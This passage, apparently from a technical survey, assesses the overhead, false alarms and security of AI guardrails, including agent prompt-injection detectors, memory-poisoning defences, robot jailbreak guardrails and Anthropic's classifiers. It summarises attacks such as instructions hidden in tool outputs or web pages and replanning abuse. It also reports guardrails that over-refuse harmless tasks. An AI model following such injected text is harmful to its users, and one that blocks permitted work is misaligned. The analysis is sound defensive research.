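The 2025 guardrail *SoK* combines overhead, security and usefulness in a single ranking. It tested 13 guardrail configurations with Llama 3 8B as the protected model and measured the delay on 1,805 benign prompts, using H800 graphics processors. Most configurations added no more than about half a second. The slowest were GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before judging a text, and Gradient Cuff, which estimates gradients of the protected model's tendency to refuse.

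GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff are both slow, but they differ in memory use. GuardReasoner loads a separate language model and needed the most memory, while Gradient Cuff needed almost none because it reuses the protected model. A defender with spare time but little memory might therefore accept Gradient Cuff and reject GuardReasoner.

For the same guardrail, checking the model's response added more delay than checking the user's request, because a response check must wait for the model to finish writing. On attacked prompts, a request check can even make the average added delay negative, because the model doesn't answer blocked prompts. Delay measured on attacks is therefore a poor guide to the delay that ordinary users experience.

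The researchers ranked the configurations on five measures: attack success rate, share of attacks passing the guardrail, extra delay, extra memory, and false positive rate. They rescaled each measure so that the best configuration scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the five scores. The table shows eight of the 13 configurations.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Rank by attack success | Delay score | Memory score | Combined rank |
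|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, on requests | 13.5% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 13 |
| GuardReasoner, on responses | 14.1% | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11 |
| WildGuard, on requests | 14.3% | 3 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 6 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 4 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 5 |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 15.0% | 5 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 3 |
| WildGuard, on responses | 15.8% | 6 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 4 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
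| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 12 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 9 |

GuardReasoner, applied to requests, falls from first place to last when the ranking also counts resource use and false alarms, while Prompt Guard, a small classifier, rises from eighth to first. Their attack success rates differ by only 2.8 points, so many defenders would reasonably prefer Prompt Guard. But Prompt Guard relies heavily on the protected model. It let through 60 per cent of the attacks, and the overall success rate stayed low because Llama 3 refused many of them. With a model that refuses less often, the difference in attack success could be much larger.

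The combined score is seriously flawed because it would rank running no guardrail above seven of the 13 guardrails. Without a guardrail, the attack success rate was 23.7 per cent, but there would be no added delay, memory use or false alarms, so the formula would give a score of about 0.68. The perplexity filter ranks above both versions of GuardReasoner even though it stopped almost no attacks. Rescaling also hides the size of the differences, because the slowest guardrail scores 0 for delay whether it adds one second or one minute.

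A defender can avoid these problems by first setting limits on overhead and false alarms, as with a clean-loss budget, and then choosing the most secure guardrail within them. If the delay limit excludes GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff, the most secure remaining option is WildGuard applied to requests, which is 0.8 points behind the most secure guardrail overall. But it wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. If the defender allows at most 5 per cent of these prompts to be blocked, the choice becomes WildGuard applied to responses, which has an attack success rate of 15.8 per cent.

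### Guardrails for robots

Overhead is harder to measure when a task has many steps and a guardrail can stop it partway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guardrails on a simulated household robot whose actions a language model plans. They used 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous ones disguised with five kinds of jailbreak. The hazard rate is the share of dangerous tasks in which the robot caused the harm. The results below use GPT-4o as the planner.

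| Guardrail | Hazard rate | Latency ratio on safe tasks | Guardrail's own time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1 | – |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 4.45 | 22.81 s |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 2.67 | 9.72 s |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, eight versions | 19.6% to 34.1% | 0.96 to 1.15 | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 2.77 | 7.59 s |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 1.03 | 0.00 s |

AgentSpec matches actions against fixed rules, which takes almost no time. RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every action, and MADRA uses several language models to debate each instruction.

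A latency ratio of 0.96 means that the robot's tasks took less time on average with the guardrail, probably because wrongly blocked tasks ended early. Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds and a guardrail needs 1 second to check it. If the guardrail blocks 10 per cent of safe tasks immediately after the check, the average time is 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 1 = 19 seconds and the ratio is 0.95, although every completed task took longer. Evaluators should therefore also report the ratio for tasks that the guardrail allowed.

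Measuring only the guardrail's own time avoids this problem but leaves out work the guardrail causes elsewhere. RoboGuard itself takes less time than MADRA but has a slightly higher latency ratio, probably because it sends rejected plans back to the planner, whose time the last column excludes.

RoboSafe ranks first by a wide margin on hazard rate. But when Wang and colleagues averaged five measures of defence, usefulness and speed, it ranked last of 12 configurations with each of the two planning models they tried. The version of Llama Guard that reads only the instruction text ranked first on this average, with a hazard rate of 20.1 per cent.

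RoboSafe's main problem is false alarms. It interrupted 91 per cent of safe tasks, and the robot completed only 11.3 per cent of safe tasks, compared with 64.8 per cent without a guardrail. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring goodput, the number of requests successfully completed per unit of time, because it reflects both delays and failed tasks. The robot needed about 25 times as long per completed task with RoboSafe as without a guardrail, and about 5 per cent longer with AgentSpec.

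Evaluators should time a defence on attacked inputs as well as benign ones. When the text-only Llama Guard checked the instruction, it blocked attacks in 2 to 6 per cent of the time the unguarded robot would have taken. When it waited for a complete plan, it took 30 to 88 per cent of that time. RoboGuard took up to 3.81 times as long as the unguarded robot, because each rejected plan led to another round of planning. An attacker could use this replanning to keep the robot busy without ever getting a harmful action past the guardrail.

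## Costs on ordinary traffic and in deployed systems

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of benign requests raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If someone spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 336 hours. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

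Overhead and lost accuracy also affect mostly benign requests. In this example, a filter that adds 100 milliseconds to each request uses nearly 28 hours of processing time, ten seconds of it on attacks. A filter that lowers clean accuracy by 1 point causes about 10,000 wrong answers and can stop at most 100 attacks. That may be worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 100 times as much harm as a wrong answer, but to judge this the defender needs a precise estimate of how often the defence causes errors on benign requests, which small tests don't provide. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign inputs, its true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 false alarms in a million requests.

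### Testing defences with no attack present

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of four defences on language-model agents when nobody is attacking. The agents store memories from a long conversation and retrieve them later to answer questions. The defences target memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that the agent stores and later treats as fact.

- **Sanitisation** blocks any turn of the conversation that matches one of eight text patterns typical of injected instructions.
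- **Provenance checking** blocks turns that did not come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** asks a language model whether each turn is suspicious.
- **The reranker** asks a language model whether to trust or drop each memory that the agent retrieves.

Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five conversations and 255 questions about them. The six conditions were no defence, each of the four defences alone, and all four together. The same model answered the questions and ran the defences in every condition. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input, so Bhowmik ran each condition three times and counted a question as answered correctly if at least two runs got it right.

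The comparison was paired, which means that it used the change in each question's result when the defence was added. For one conversation with n questions, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (y_defended − y_undefended),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The final figure is the average over the five conversations. Undefended accuracy ranged from 48.5 to 80.0 per cent between conversations, so an unpaired comparison could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The table covers the 200 questions that the conversations answer. The other 55 tested whether the agent would admit that it did not know, and no defence had a detectable effect on those. Extra tokens are a percentage of what the undefended agent used.

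| Defence | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Benign items withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | Includes zero | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 169 of 7,650 memories | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 9 turns and 101 memories | 4.5% |

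The 4.7-point gain is probably not a real benefit, because blocking one turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, and stored memories also vary by chance. With provenance checking, accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points even though the defence blocked nothing. It also raised no false alarms, but this means little because the dataset does not show where a turn came from and the defence treated every turn as the user's.

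The reranker's main fault was dropping memories without good reason, which accuracy alone would not have shown. It dropped at least one memory on 14.9 per cent of the questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of these decisions without knowing how the agent had answered, and Bhowmik settled the four that the annotator was unsure about. In 48 of the 50 cases, nothing in the memory's content justified dropping it. The memory was relevant to the question in 26 of them, but only three of those questions went from a right answer to a wrong one. The reranker dropped the same memory 2.4 times on average, so the 50 decisions may include repeats and provide less evidence than 50 separate memories would.

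### A change of model mistaken for a cost

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But in that version the undefended agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while the reranker and the agent it protected used GPT-4o mini. When Bhowmik ran GPT-4o mini with no defence, accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with Gemini, about two-thirds of the reported drop. Adding the reranker lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the split is approximate.

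Nothing in the earlier results had looked wrong. The study now checks automatically that every call reaches the intended model. The earlier code had also counted a text as safe when a call to the defence failed, which can make a defence seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would if it worked properly.

With the same model in both conditions, the reranker caused no detectable loss of clean accuracy, but its interval includes a loss of 2.6 points, which would mean 26,000 more wrong answers per million questions. The test therefore can't confirm that the reranker stays within a clean-loss budget of 2 points. Narrowing the margin of error from 3.2 points to half a point would take about 8,200 questions instead of 200. The study would also need more conversations. With only five, a test that treats each conversation as one observation cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, however large the effect.

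### A detector that stops the agent

Some defences reduce performance on ordinary tasks enough for even a small test to detect. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and hid attackers' instructions in some of the data that the agents' tools returned. Without attacks or defences, GPT-4o completed 69.0 per cent of the tasks. Bhowmik, citing the benchmark, reports that adding a prompt injection detector reduced this to 41.5 per cent. Debenedetti and colleagues confirm that performance fell, writing that the detector has too many false positives and significantly degrades the agent's usefulness.

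The detector was a ready-made classifier that read every tool output and stopped the agent if it flagged one. Each extra tool call therefore added another chance of a false alarm, as each extra segment does when long documents are checked in segments. The fall in the share of tasks completed, from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent, means that the agent failed about 40 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. If each task took five calls and the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 9.7 per cent per call would cause this drop.

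The published margin of error for the undefended agent, 3.6 points, is too small. It fits a sample of 629, the number of pairings between a user's task and an attacker's goal, but there are only 97 different user tasks. The margin should be about 9 points, but the fall is still far too large to be chance.

The detector reduced the attack success rate to about 8 per cent, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.0 to 21.1 per cent. Another defence, repeating the user's request after each tool call, raised task completion without an attack to 85.5 per cent, presumably because it kept the agent's attention on the task. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this defence would survive an adaptive attack. They also reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent without a detector, by making the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data.

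### Gmail's malware detection

Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, showed that changing 13 bytes of a file could fool Magika in 90 per cent of cases. With Gmail's permission, they sent themselves a malicious PDF that got through.

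They then tried adversarial training, with attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on benign files was 99 per cent without adversarial training, 97 per cent after training with 10-byte attacks and below 90 per cent after training with 15-byte attacks. The training protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than those used in training, and nearly every larger attack succeeded.

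A fall in accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent triples the number of errors. In a million attachments, 20,000 more would go to the wrong scanner. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue the method because even a small drop would affect millions of users, and because attackers could train their own models in the same way.

The percentages do not predict performance in Gmail, because the 1,130 test files included ten of each of 113 types, whereas real email contains far more of some types than others. The team also chose among training checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set, so the figures for adversarial training may be slightly too favourable.

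Google instead deployed a private model that classifies scrambled files. One round of the encryption method AES first scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key. Full AES uses many rounds, after which changing a single bit alters the whole block unpredictably. That would make the files too hard to classify, and accuracy fell sharply as the team added rounds. One round takes less than a microsecond per file, and Nasr and colleagues describe its effect on accuracy as small.

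Against this model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The attacker may know the method but not the key or the private model. This is more reasonable than assuming that the method is secret, because a defender can replace a leaked key. But an attacker who obtains the model and key, or who can change many bytes, can still succeed.

### A phishing detector's cost per website

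In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied language models that judge whether a website is a phishing site. Attackers can hide text for the model in the page, such as a claim that the site is a university training exercise. The proposed defence, InjectDefuser, marks page content as untrusted, supplies the real domain names of well-known brands, and checks the format of the model's answer.

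The researchers measured false positives on 250 legitimate but obscure websites. This is a harder test than using famous sites, which a model may recognise.

| Model | Attack success, standard prompt | With InjectDefuser | False positives, standard prompt | With InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
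| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence looks excellent with GPT-5, but with Gemma 3 it would block a quarter of legitimate sites and still miss more than a third of the attacks. A defender who uses a different model can't rely on either result. The attack figures are also too favourable, because the researchers did not test attacks adapted to the defence.

The low false positive rates are imprecise. GPT-5's rate of 1.2 per cent means it wrongly flagged three of 250 websites, so the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. For a million sites, that is roughly 2,000 to 35,000 false alarms.

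Koide and colleagues also give the time and cost per website with GPT-5. InjectDefuser's own processing took 3.08 of the 14.65 seconds per site, not counting any extra time the model spent reading the longer prompt. The prompt grew by at least 573 tokens, which cost about $0.00072. For a million sites, the extra tokens would cost about $720 and the extra processing would take 856 hours. False alarms could easily be the largest expense. At a rate of 1.2 per cent there would be 12,000, and checking them at two minutes each would take a person 400 hours.

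### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published figures on refusals and computing for the filters that guard its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate language models to recognise dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution.

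Their main results come from different versions of the system. Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. No attacker found a method that worked on all ten test questions. A later version, designed to block questions about chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to below 5 per cent, but the human attackers had not tested it. The results therefore don't show that any one version both added few refusals and withstood months of human attack.

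Sharma and colleagues chose the later version's thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits on three kinds of benign conversation. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 points to the false positive rate on conversations with several turns. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned their backdoor repair in much the same way.

The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate came from 5,000 sampled conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. An average can also hide a large effect on a small group, and the researchers found a more noticeable rise in refusals for harmless chemistry questions. If 1 per cent of requests were about chemistry and the filter refused a fifth of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 points.

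*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. It defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that drew detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
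| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The saving comes from running the expensive classifier only on suspicious requests. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share e of requests to the second, the average cost is

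C = c₁ + e · c₂.

With two classifiers in sequence, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of requests, so C was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations and uses almost no extra compute. The probe passes on 5.5 per cent of requests, so C is about 0.055 times c₂. This is roughly an eighth of the figure for two classifiers, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

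The amount of computation the filter needs depends on the traffic. If a change in ordinary requests doubled the share passed to the second classifier, that amount would also double. An attacker might deliberately cause such an increase, as in the *GateDrain* experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for the production system, about a third lower than their own measurement of 0.073 per cent for the previous generation. They also compare the production system's rate with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold fall, but that comparison is not like for like. The production system refused about 140 more requests per million than the two-classifier system but needed much less computation.

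The evidence that the production system is also harder to attack is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The table's counts also omit some successful attacks, because attackers outside the bounty programme broke the two-classifier system more completely than anyone inside it.

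### Evidence from company reports

Only the company that runs a service can measure refusals on all of its traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a filter judges live requests without affecting the answers. A shadow deployment gives a far better estimate of how often a rare event happens than a test on a few hundred inputs. Company reports can also reveal faults outside the model. During the 2025 tests, a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

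But the refusal rate on live traffic includes any real attacks that the filter caught, so it is not a false positive rate. In the example at the start of this section, a filter that refused 0.05 per cent of a million requests would refuse 500. At most 100 of those could be attacks, so at least 400 would be false alarms. A shadow deployment also cannot show how people react to a refusal. Some may rephrase the request and be refused again, and others may leave.

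Evaluations should state the baseline for each cost figure. The production system's 3.5 per cent is a percentage of the cost of Anthropic's previous filter, not of the cost of running the model without a filter. If the previous filter still added 23.7 per cent to the cost of the model, the new one would add about 0.8 per cent. This is only a rough guess, because both the filters and the protected models had changed since 2025.

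Outsiders cannot repeat measurements made on a company's private traffic, and Sharma and colleagues withhold some details of their method for security reasons. The company also decides which results to publish. Its report can be good evidence that a defence ran at a stated refusal rate on its own service, but it is much weaker evidence of how the defence compares with a rival's or how it would perform elsewhere.

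### What a defender needs besides time and accuracy

Two defences with the same accuracy and running time may require very different things from the people who operate them.

| Defence | Access or training needed | Extra data | What the operator must maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG or median filter | None | Benign validation images | The setting |
| Memory reranker | Calls to a language model | None | The prompt |
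| InjectDefuser | Calls to a language model | Brands' domain names, if used | The list of names |
| Gmail's scrambled input | A retrained model | Training files | The secret key and a private model |
| Anthropic's 2025 filter | Separate trained classifiers | Synthetic examples and benign text | The written rules and the thresholds |
| Anthropic's 2026 filter | A trained classifier, plus the protected model's activations | Similar training data | The rules, the thresholds and a probe for each model |

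Limited access to a model can rule out a defence. A company that rents a language model through an online service usually can't read the model's internal activations, so it could not use Anthropic's probe, however little computing the probe needs. It could still put a separate classifier in front of the model.

If a defence depends on something that changes, the defender has to pay for retraining repeatedly. Gmail's private model learns from files scrambled with one key, so replacing a leaked key would mean retraining the model. A probe reads one model's activations, so the defender would normally have to train a new probe for the next version.

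Some defences need data that is hard to get or quickly goes out of date. Koide and colleagues made their list of brand domains optional because keeping it complete and current costs money. Sharma and colleagues paid contractors for benign text instead of using customers' conversations. A smaller company that cannot afford contractors may have to calibrate on public data that differs from its own traffic.

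A defence may need recalibrating even when the defender changes nothing. During Bhowmik's project, the same code with the same inputs first stored 282 memories from a conversation and later stored 225, apparently because the provider had changed the hosted model. A defender who relies on such a model needs to keep measuring false alarms after launch. If refusals are rare, detecting a change takes many requests. If a filter's refusal rate doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of refusals in 1,000 requests would rise from 0.5 to 1, which is too small a difference to detect. In 100,000 requests, it would rise from 50 to 100.
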